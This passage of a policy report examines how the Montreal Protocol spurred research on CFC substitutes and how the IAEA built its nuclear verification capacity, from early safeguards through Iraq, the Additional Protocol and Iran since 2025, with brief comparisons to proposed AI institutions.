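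Dugoua compiled a list of 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Seven were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still contain some chlorine but do less damage to ozone, and seven were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain none. Chemists had long known these molecules, at least on paper and in the laboratory. But industry did not know how toxic they were, and it lacked a cheap way to make most of them in bulk and equipment that could run on them. Dugoua searched American patents and the journals in the ScienceDirect database for every name of each molecule, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. For comparison, she used hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that are unrelated to ozone depletion.

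Her main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group's counts after 1987 from the change in the substitutes' counts. This removes any growth shared by both groups, such as growth from a general rise in chemical research. To form the comparison group, she excluded pollutants with far more patents or articles than the substitutes, then chose the 28 whose counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. She also adjusted for differences in the subjects the documents discussed.

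Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents and 2.2 articles a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison group would predict, an increase of almost 400 percent, and about 13 more articles, an increase of 576 percent (500 percent in the paper's introduction). The effect became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles.

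This method counts many patents more than once because they mention more than one substitute, so 3,270 patents become 5,999 observations. Dugoua therefore ran a second analysis that treats the 14 molecules as one and counts each patent once. She compared the combined group with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of pollutants that matches the substitutes' record up to 1985.

| Method | Extra patents a year | Increase in patents | Extra articles a year | Increase in articles |
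|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, per substitute | 21 | almost 400% | 13 | 576% |
| Synthetic control, all 14 together | 84 | about 135% | 49 | about 177% |

The synthetic-control figures are safer to quote because they avoid the double counting. Dugoua also checked whether chance could have produced them by applying the same procedure to each comparison chemical as if it were a CFC substitute. From 1989, the gap for the real substitutes was larger than the gaps for most of the comparison chemicals.

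The estimates are the same in the working paper, Dugoua (2021), and the 2023 manuscript, which dates from three days before the *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted the article. The abstract of the journal version, Dugoua (2025), reports that the protocol increased science and innovation on alternatives but gives no percentages.

### Were the substitutes already there?

The rise in patents could be misleading if companies had developed substitutes earlier and kept them secret until they had a market. Dugoua argues that they would then have applied for patents as soon as the treaty was signed. Several companies were working on the same molecules, so anyone who waited risked losing the patent to a competitor. Secrecy was also hard to maintain, because a producer had to test a substitute with the companies that would use it, such as electronics manufacturers. Hidden inventions should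 therefore have led to a burst of patents in the months after September 1987.

The monthly counts rise gradually for two years, with no such burst, and the pattern is much the same for companies with and without earlier patents on substitutes. Of the 566 companies that patented substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 percent of the patents. In the first weeks, DuPont and another American producer, Allied, applied for some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on certain technologies. But most of their patents came after 1989.

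This is good evidence that producers had no stock of finished inventions, but weaker evidence that they had no stock of knowledge. The $70 million that DuPont spent in the 1970s presumably taught it which molecules were worth pursuing, and Falkner notes that the company revived its research programme in 1986, before the treaty existed. Its spending then rose to over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In 1988, observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, the leading replacement in refrigeration, before 1993. A year later, DuPont said it would start production by the end of 1990.

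Producers also cooperated on research that none of them could use to gain an advantage over the others. In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen companies from around the world founded two joint programmes, one to test the toxicity of substitutes and one to study their effects on the environment. This cooperation began only after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, and it fits Benedick's account better than the claim that producers already had substitutes ready.

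The joint programmes also point to a possible weakness in Dugoua's method. She took 12 of her 14 molecules from a December 1988 report on the environmental effects of substitutes, published more than a year after the treaty. If companies chose which molecules to study partly because these were already attracting research, the list would favour molecules whose counts were about to rise. That would probably make her estimates somewhat too high. It is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because engineers who wanted something that behaved like a CFC had only a limited set of molecules to choose from.

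A deeper problem is that other things changed besides the treaty. In March 1988, scientists established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. To check whether consumer pressure might explain the research, Dugoua looked at six substitutes that companies used only where consumers would not see them, such as in industrial cooling plants. Patents on nearly all of them also rose sharply. That makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out fear of national laws, which would have affected industrial uses too.

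Dugoua's estimate compares the actual world with one that had a few cheap measures, such as the aerosol bans, but no treaty, no later amendments and no domestic laws to carry them out. Maxwell and Briscoe describe an industry that expected strict American regulation if it did nothing. If they are right, that threat would have led to some research on substitutes even without the treaty, and it explains part of the increase Dugoua measured. The treaty itself extended the market beyond the United States and removed the advantage of competitors in countries with weaker rules. Nobody has measured how much of the research each of these three factors produced.

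Patent counts also measure only new activity, whereas an account of the ozone treaty's effect on technology would ideally include the value it destroyed in older patents. *Estimating Technological Gains and Losses from Environmental Regulation* proposes a method that uses patent holders' decisions about whether to keep paying for their patents to estimate both gains and losses. It applies the method to the Kigali Amendment, through which the treaty's parties later restricted HFCs because these gases warm the climate.

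### How a 50 percent cut became a phase-out

The 1987 treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. Industry had lobbied against a full ban, and negotiators failed to get one. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they chose an earlier date. Both meetings also added to the list of controlled chemicals. This is a ratchet, a design in which modest first obligations tighten as compliance becomes cheaper or easier to check.

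Dugoua explains the ratchet with a simple model in which each country pays for its own cuts and all countries share the benefit. In standard models of this kind, the cost of cutting stays constant, so countries agree to little more than they would have done alone. Dugoua adds learning, so that each unit of emissions cut in one period multiplies the marginal cost (the cost of cutting one more unit) in the next period by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the rate of learning.

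Suppose the marginal cost starts at 10, *r* is 0.1, and governments will agree to a complete phase-out only if the cost falls below 6. If a first treaty requires them to cut 5 units, the cost in the next period is 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, and the phase-out becomes acceptable. If the treaty requires only 2 units, the cost falls to 8.1 and governments still refuse. Without a binding cut, it stays at 10. In this example, a modest first step works only if it is large enough to force companies to learn something and binding enough that they expect to need what they learn. The trade restrictions on non-parties helped create that expectation.

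The dates fit the model only loosely. The increase in patents first becomes clear in 1989, and most of the new substitutes were not yet on sale when the London meeting took place in June 1990, so governments there relied mainly on what they expected substitutes to cost. DuPont's 1988 announcement mattered because the company was best placed to know those costs. The benefits of a phase-out had also risen, since scientists had by then found ozone losses over populated regions. By the Copenhagen meeting, companies had more experience with alternatives, so the second tightening is the better example of learning.

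Some of the cheapest ways to cut CFC use needed little new chemistry. Companies could recycle CFCs, leak less of them, or replace spray cans with pumps. The electronics industry, which used CFC-113 as a cleaning solvent, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont to offer a replacement. This destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Maxwell and Briscoe list other disappointments for the company, including an American tax on windfall profits from CFCs and an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute in production at the time. Even if DuPont shaped the treaty to suit itself in 1987, it had much less control over how the treaty later changed.

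### Who decided which cuts were feasible?

Article 6 of the protocol obliged the parties to review their limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, with advice from panels of experts. Separate panels covered the science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology panel had committees for particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and solvents. Many committee members came from companies that made or bought the chemicals.

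Governments needed industry experts on the technology panel because the companies had the technical knowledge. An engineer who ran a circuit-board factory, for example, could judge more easily than an official whether it could do without CFC-113. It was also risky for a member to exaggerate by calling a cut impossible, because another member's company might already have made it. In 1989 the panel concluded that a nearly complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000 was technically feasible, and the next year the parties agreed to a complete one. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the panel's assessments a large share of the credit for how quickly the rules tightened.

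Even with the panels, governments still depended on industry. Falkner argues that corporate decisions about technology shaped what governments thought possible, and that negotiators never seriously considered public research programmes as an alternative. His example is the British producer ICI, which invested more decisively in HFCs than DuPont did and tried to persuade its government that an early switch to them was feasible. DuPont and some other producers were expanding both HCFCs and HFCs. European governments, apart from France, later pushed for earlier limits on HCFCs than the United States wanted. The advice governments received was probably most useful where companies had competing products to promote, because at least one company then had an interest in showing that a deeper cut was possible.

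### Methyl bromide

Producers had less to gain from phasing out methyl bromide than from phasing out CFCs. Farmers used this gas to kill pests in the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and exporters used it to fumigate goods. The parties added it to the protocol in 1992, and in 1997 they agreed that rich countries would phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. The rules exempted fumigation for quarantine and before shipment, as well as "critical uses" for which growers had no feasible alternative.

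The few companies that made methyl bromide had no equivalent of HFC-134a to sell in its place. The alternatives were steam, resistant plants, changes in farming methods and other companies' pesticides, and the best choice varied with the crop and the soil. The burden of the phase-out was also more concentrated. A higher price for refrigerant is a small expense spread over millions of refrigerator buyers, whereas strawberry growers in California and Florida faced a direct threat to their harvests and had good access to politicians. The phase-out was supposed to be complete in 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 use.

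The trade rules and the review process were the same as for CFCs, so the difference in speed supports Maxwell and Briscoe's view that producers' interests mattered a great deal. But resistance only delayed the phase-out and did not stop it. The parties had to approve exemptions repeatedly, growers had to show that they were looking for alternatives, and the permitted quantities shrank. American strawberry fields lost their exemption after 2016, though the limits still do not cover quarantine fumigation.

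### Inflated baselines

The treaty set its first limits as percentages of each country's 1986 output and consumption. A producer that expected this could gain by making more CFCs beforehand. If it raised its output from 100 to 110 units, a freeze would allow it 110 rather than 100, and a 50 percent cut would leave it 55 rather than 50. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2005), in *Production of chlorofluorocarbons in anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, find signs of such an increase.

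The evidence that companies inflated their baselines also has an innocent explanation. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, demand for CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams was growing in the mid-1980s and had more than offset the loss of aerosol sales. Governments also signed the treaty after the base year had ended, so a company that wanted to inflate its baseline would have had to guess which year would count. Developing countries had a better opportunity to inflate theirs, because they knew that their CFC baseline would be the average of 1995 to 1997.

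However much gaming occurred, the later tightening made it matter less. A 50% cut from an inflated baseline allows more CFCs than the same cut from an accurate one, but a complete phase-out brings both to zero. The lasting harm came from the extra CFCs that companies released before the phase-out took effect.

### The illegal CFC-11

By 2010 every party was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for ordinary uses, and governments reported almost no production. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that the chemical's concentration in the air was still falling, but that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The paper calculated that emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

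Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how winds carry gases. They found that emissions from eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported in 2018 that Chinese foam manufacturers admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

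Chinese authorities inspected foam companies and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the increase, as Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021. The violation lasted several years but ended soon after scientists made it public.

This case complicates the story of producers who came to support the phase-out. Maxwell and Briscoe observed in 1997 that large chemical companies were joint winners under the treaty, while the main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, because they could not compete in the new markets. The incentives that persuaded DuPont did little for a small foam factory with a cheap illegal supplier. The treaty also relied on governments to report their own production, and those reports did not reveal the problem. Scientists found it using measurement networks that had begun before the treaty,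 so the capacity to detect this violation largely predated the treaty. Many other regions had no station close enough to trace emissions in the same way.

Some CFCs still enter the air legally. Inside Climate News reports that the protocol permits CFCs that form as by-products when companies make other chemicals, and does not require companies to destroy them. These emissions are separate from the CFC-11 case.

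CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, so the ozone layer recovers slowly even after production stops. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), by the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP, found that recovery was under way. If countries keep to the current rules, it projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

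## How did the IAEA gain the ability to verify?

Like the Montreal Protocol's controls, nuclear safeguards start with governments' own reports, but the IAEA sends inspectors to check them. The agency could not do this when it opened in 1957. It had a broad mandate, but no inspection procedures and almost no nuclear material under its supervision. David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) and Elisabeth Roehrlich's *Inspectors for Peace* (2022) trace how this changed. Fischer helped to negotiate the agency's statute and then worked for it, while Roehrlich is a historian who drew on archives.

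A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel with up to 5 percent, and weapons designers usually want around 90 percent. Enrichment plants raise the share, today mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants chemically separate it from the used fuel. Producing these materials is the hardest part of making a simple bomb, so safeguards focus on them.

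### From single reactors to whole countries

The 1957 Statute let the agency apply safeguards to material and equipment it supplied, and to anything else a state asked it to cover. Within those limits, inspectors were to have access "at all times to all places and data". The drafters expected the agency to act as a bank, with uranium-rich countries making deposits and others drawing on them. But the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly, so little material passed through the agency and its inspectors had little to inspect. Fischer recounts that the first request came in 1958, when Japan asked for three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor. Canada provided the uranium through the agency, which then had to work out how to check its use.

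In 1961, the Board of Governors, the group of member states that takes most of the agency's decisions, approved general rules. The rules, published as INFCIRC/26, covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, which meant research reactors and the smallest power stations. Inspectors could examine a covered reactor's design, operating records and fuel. The narrow scope was a political compromise. India had led the opposition, with Soviet support, arguing that safeguards would burden countries that bought nuclear technology but not those that built their own.

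Soviet policy changed in about 1963, partly because Moscow worried about a West German bomb. Suppliers were also starting to export full-sized power stations, which the 1961 rules did not cover. The Board extended the rules to large reactors in 1964 and replaced them the next year with INFCIRC/66. It extended the new rules to reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968. Inspectors could now follow material from one safeguarded plant to another. But each agreement applied to particular facilities and materials, so a government could build a second plant and keep inspectors out of it. Some older exports had no agency safeguards. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s in return for a promise of peaceful use.

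The NPT removed this choice for its non-nuclear parties, which had to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. A committee of member states negotiated the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, in 1970. Under it, each government declares its material, keeps a national accounting system and lets the agency verify the accounts. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries feared that inspectors would expose commercial secrets and impose costs that competitors in nuclear-armed states would escape. They got routine inspections limited to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. The United States and Britain also offered to open their own civilian plants to inspectors, so that the burden would look less one-sided.

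These comprehensive agreements let the agency check a country's entire declared stock, but they gave inspectors less freedom to look around than the Statute had provided for. They also allowed special inspections at other places, though the agency never used this right to search for an undeclared facility before the 1990s.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Material accounting works much like a shop's stocktaking. Over a set period, usually a year, the inspectors check this sum:

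material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but the closing count finds 585 kg, so 15 kg is unaccounted for. The difference is almost never zero, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some material sticks to pipes and tanks. The inspectors have to decide whether 15 kg is an ordinary error or a sign that somebody has taken plutonium.

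IAEA inspectors use a benchmark called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so the plutonium figure is higher than the roughly 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb. Critics have long argued that the figures are too high because a skilled designer could use less.

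Now suppose the invented plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures this flow with an uncertainty of 1 percent. That uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors can't tell from the missing 15 kg whether any material was taken. If 80 kg is the standard deviation of the error, inspectors who want no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in an honest year can raise an alarm only when at least about 132 kg appears to be missing. If the operator takes 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5 to about 6 percent. The chance of detection reaches 95 percent only if the operator takes roughly 263 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs.

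Closing the accounts every month helps detect sudden thefts. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, so the uncertainty falls to 6.7 kg, and a sudden loss of 8 kg would set off an alarm about a third of the time. But at a 5 percent false alarm rate, monthly checks produce one false alarm every 20 months on average. An operator who takes less than a kilogram a month could also still collect 8 kg in a year almost unnoticed.

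For this reason, inspectors also use evidence that doesn't depend on weighing everything. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit. Cameras record whether anything leaves a store or cooling pool between visits. Inspectors also compare a plant's pipes with its declared design to look for hidden outlets. Unannounced inspections make it riskier to remove material between scheduled ones.

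The invented plant is close to the worst case. Most safeguarded sites are far easier to check, because a power reactor's fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. But real plants that handle loose material do have this problem. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up inside the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan. Nobody showed that any was missing, but the operator had to recover most of it before the agency could verify the accounts properly.

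### Who paid for the inspectors and their tools?

Much of the IAEA's early work was inspecting reactors and fuel that the United States had sold to other countries. From the mid-1950s, the United States sold these under bilateral agreements that gave American inspectors the right to check how buyers used them. In the 1960s, it began handing these inspections over to the IAEA. Without the agency, supplier states would therefore still have done some inspections, but only of their own exports, and other countries would have had less reason to trust the results.

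A supplier that insisted on safeguards risked losing sales to one that did not. Suppliers dealt with this nuclear version of leakage by agreeing on common conditions. After India's test, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines, published in 1978, made IAEA safeguards a condition for selling listed equipment and material. In 1992 the group began requiring buyers outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. A country that wanted imported reactors then had a commercial reason to accept these broader inspections, much as South Korea had one to join the ozone treaty.

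Inspectors also needed places to practise. In the 1960s the United States let them work at several of its reactors, including the Yankee power station in Massachusetts, and Britain opened its Bradwell station to them. Both countries already had nuclear weapons, so they didn't need checking, but the visits let the agency test its methods on full-sized reactors before it had many to inspect elsewhere.

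The IAEA opened its laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, in the early 1960s and added one for analysing safeguards samples in the 1970s. Inspectors could then send uranium and plutonium from a plant to chemists who did not work for the plant's owner. The agency added a clean laboratory for analysing traces of nuclear material in the mid-1990s, and a later modernisation cost around €80 million. Laboratories in member states share the work, which adds capacity and allows a second laboratory to check a disputed result.

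Member states pay for safeguards through the agency's regular budget, with reduced shares for poorer countries. That budget hardly grew in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003, although the amount of material under safeguards kept rising. The agency therefore relied on voluntary national support programmes to develop much of its new equipment. The United States set up the first in the late 1970s, and the programmes have since paid for cameras, measuring instruments and experts on loan. Since 1980, Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, has trained inspectors to measure nuclear material without opening its container. According to *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026), the United Arab Emirates now runs a support programme too.

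This arrangement let a small agency use equipment it could not have developed alone. It also left the agency dependent on a few rich countries, most of which had strong views about whom it should investigate.

Roehrlich offers another explanation for why states tolerated inspections. She argues that the agency gained the legitimacy it needed by both promoting nuclear technology and policing it, although the two tasks look contradictory. A government that saw little benefit in inspections might still value help with radiotherapy or crop research. The argument is plausible for the many developing countries that never planned a weapon, but it is harder to test for the few that did, because they had their own reasons to stay in an agency that could help them obtain nuclear expertise.

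### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and later accepted comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check research reactor fuel, some of it highly enriched. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they found the declared uranium in place.

After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to accept a Security Council resolution that let inspectors go wherever they wanted. They uncovered a secret weapons programme that had employed thousands of people. Its engineers had tried several ways to enrich uranium and had got furthest with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Part of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspectors had no right to enter. Iraqi scientists had also separated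 a few grams of plutonium without declaring it.

The accounts for Iraq's declared fuel had been correct but of little use, because the programme relied mainly on material that Iraq never declared. The agency had looked for diversion from known plants, as its members had told it to, and it had neither the budget nor the inspection rights to look for unknown ones. It might have asked for a special inspection, but it had no specific information to justify one. National intelligence services had also missed much of the programme, and coalition bombers left some of its main sites with little or no damage because nobody had understood their purpose.

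The agency made an almost equally troubling discovery in 1995, after the head of Iraq's weapons programmes defected. Iraq had started a crash project in 1990 to extract the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and build a bomb. The plan exploited the gap of about six months between inspections, but the war interrupted it. If Iraq had succeeded, inspectors would probably have found the fuel missing, but perhaps too late for anyone to act.

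### Looking for what states had not declared

The agency first made fuller use of the powers it already had. In 1992 the Board confirmed that special inspections could extend to undeclared places. It also changed when governments must provide design information for new plants. The old deadline was only 180 days before a plant received nuclear material, by which time it could be nearly finished. The revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires governments to provide the information as soon as they decide to build the plant.

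North Korea was the first hard test of the new approach. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors wiped surfaces in its reprocessing plant with cloths, and analysis of the particles pointed to several rounds of separation over a longer period. The United States then gave the agency satellite photographs of two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. The agency asked for a special inspection in 1993, and North Korea refused. The agency had shown that the declaration was false, but it could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had.

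In the mid-1990s, the IAEA began routinely using environmental sampling, which involves wiping surfaces to collect particles. Handling uranium or plutonium releases dust that is very hard to clean away completely, so inspectors can find evidence of work that stopped years earlier. The mix of isotopes in a single grain can show how far someone enriched the uranium or roughly when they separated the plutonium. The method works only if inspectors can reach the right building, and it detects contamination from imported equipment as readily as traces of local activity.

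Wider access needed new legal authority, so the Board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare uranium mines, certain research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit these places and any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also request access elsewhere to resolve a question.

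The agency now uses this information to assess each state as a whole. Its analysts list the ways the state could obtain material for a bomb, then look for signs of each in declarations, inspection results, satellite images, trade records and scientific publications. If they find no sign of diversion or undeclared material, the agency can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can then carry out fewer routine inspections there, which gives governments a reason to accept the protocol. Russia and some other members objected to parts of this approach in the 2010s, fearing that the agency would treat states unequally or rely too much on intelligence from their rivals.

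In the same years, the agency's inspectors were good at testing leads, but they depended on others for information the agency could not gather itself. A defector helped inspectors in Iraq find the electromagnetic equipment, and American satellites identified the North Korean waste sites. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which the agency confirmed violations.

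The IAEA still benefited from having its own capacity, because it could reject bad leads. In March 2003 it told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, and that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and their searches afterwards found no such programme either.

Some proposals for AI institutions assume that safeguards will grow in a similar way. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and expects new AI bodies to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". The nuclear record supports the first point better than the second. Officials knew in 1970 that comprehensive agreements gave them little chance of finding a secret plant, and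 this remained true for two decades, until a war exposed such a plant and reform followed. The agency's existing staff, laboratories and inspection agreements then allowed it to respond much faster than a new organisation could have.

### What the agency can verify now

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verification visits at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Elbalad News' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, which summarises the agency's annual safeguards statement. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images.

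The organisation behind this is small. The IAEA has spent roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on verification in recent years, or a little over €110,000 per facility or location. It has around 300 inspectors, and the magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that they spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, which works out to about 38 inspectors on an average day.

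What the agency can conclude varies with the agreement a state has signed. The statement for 2025 covers 190 states:

| Number of states | Agreement | What the agency concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| 63 | Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | Declared material stayed in peaceful use; work on undeclared material continues |
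| 32 | Comprehensive only | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| 11 | Comprehensive, with an outdated exemption for small quantities | No conclusion |
| 1 (Iran) | Comprehensive only | No conclusion on the material that inspectors could not verify |
| 3 (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Particular facilities and materials | Safeguarded items stayed in peaceful use |
| 5 (nuclear-weapon states in the NPT) | Voluntary | Material in selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

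More than 25 years after the Additional Protocol was introduced, the agency could rule out undeclared material in fewer than half of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. Many of the others have little or no nuclear industry, so this count overstates the gap. The European Union calls comprehensive agreements together with Additional Protocols the current standard for verification under the NPT. But no government has to accept a protocol, and 44 of the 182 states did not have one in force. North Korea has had no IAEA inspectors since it expelled them in 2009.

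### Iran since June 2025

Iran has had comprehensive safeguards since 1974. It signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and in February 2021 it ended its voluntary application of the protocol. It also stopped applying modified Code 3.1 and ended inspectors' access to the workshops where it made and assembled centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that inspectors could still measure Iran's enriched uranium but, as a result of these changes, lost track of how many centrifuges it had and could no longer give credible assurance that it had no undeclared material.

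On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear facilities. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

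Iran restored some access. In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By November inspectors had visited many of the sites that the attacks had not damaged, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board (IAEA, 2025). Iran gave them no access to the damaged sites. It ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking for information on Iran's uranium, but visits to undamaged sites continued. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and all verification in the field stopped.

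Since then inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station, first in June 2026 and then in September. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Russia and China voted against and can veto any sanctions. The agency reported on 13 November that it still could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

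The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Agency inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the 8 kg they had only estimated contained less than a fifth of a significant quantity of uranium-235. The agency now has no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the whole stock, which contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

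Remote equipment has replaced very little of this knowledge. Commercial satellite images let the agency see damage at the Natanz enrichment plant within days of the February attacks. Earlier that month, they had shown regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, but they could not show what the vehicles carried. The agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared shortly before the June 2025 war and which no inspector has seen.

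Governments disagree about how far Iran is withholding consent and how far the war has made inspection impossible. Iran's ambassador argued that air strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. In an earlier joint statement, published by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States said that Iran can arrange inspections when it wants them. The Bushehr visits lend this view some support, because they took place after an attack in the spring damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. But one of the four governments had carried out some of the bombing, and a working power station is much easier to inspect than a bombed tunnel.

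Iran also told the agency that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The agency cannot change either country's incentives. Wasil (2024) observes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that it can inspect and report but cannot punish, so enforcement depends on what the major powers want. Iran's case suggests that inspections depend on those powers too, because a state that fears attack may worry that accurate information about its nuclear stocks will be used to choose targets.

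For years the agency had open questions about Syria's nuclear activities under Bashar al-Assad, including some about a building that Israel bombed in 2007. After Assad fell, the agency's sampling methods were much the same, but the new authorities cooperated. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* reports that in September 2026 Grossi credited this cooperation with resolving the questions.

Even if Iran readmits inspectors, they may not be able to account for all of its enriched uranium. Suppose they find 400 of the 441 kg enriched to 60 percent. The missing 41 kg would contain almost exactly one significant quantity. It could be under rubble, or somebody could have moved it to a secret site. Inspectors could search the tunnels, sample other buildings and question the staff, but after such a long gap in monitoring they might never learn which had happened.

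## Did the NPT create a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons?

For the first two decades of the NPT, the IAEA had little chance of finding a secret nuclear plant, yet few of the treaty's members tried to build one, so fear of inspectors explains little of their restraint. Perhaps the treaty helped create a norm, a shared expectation that states will not acquire nuclear weapons and that a government that wants them must justify itself. Other possible explanations are that American alliances and threats restrained states, or that few leaders ever wanted the bomb.

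### What governments expected in 1963

Four countries had nuclear weapons in March 1963, when Kennedy warned about their spread. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard 2012) quotes him as fearing ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In Asterisk magazine, Carl Robichaud, a nuclear-risk grantmaker, traces the warning to a secret study that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. The study listed China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel as countries that might have the bomb by 1973. It predicted that many more would follow, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

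This forecast was reasonable at the time. Atoms for Peace was spreading reactors and the skills to run them, and about a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued a weapon from the 1950s onwards. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) discusses work by Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, who count 36 states that have had some nuclear weapons activity since 1945.

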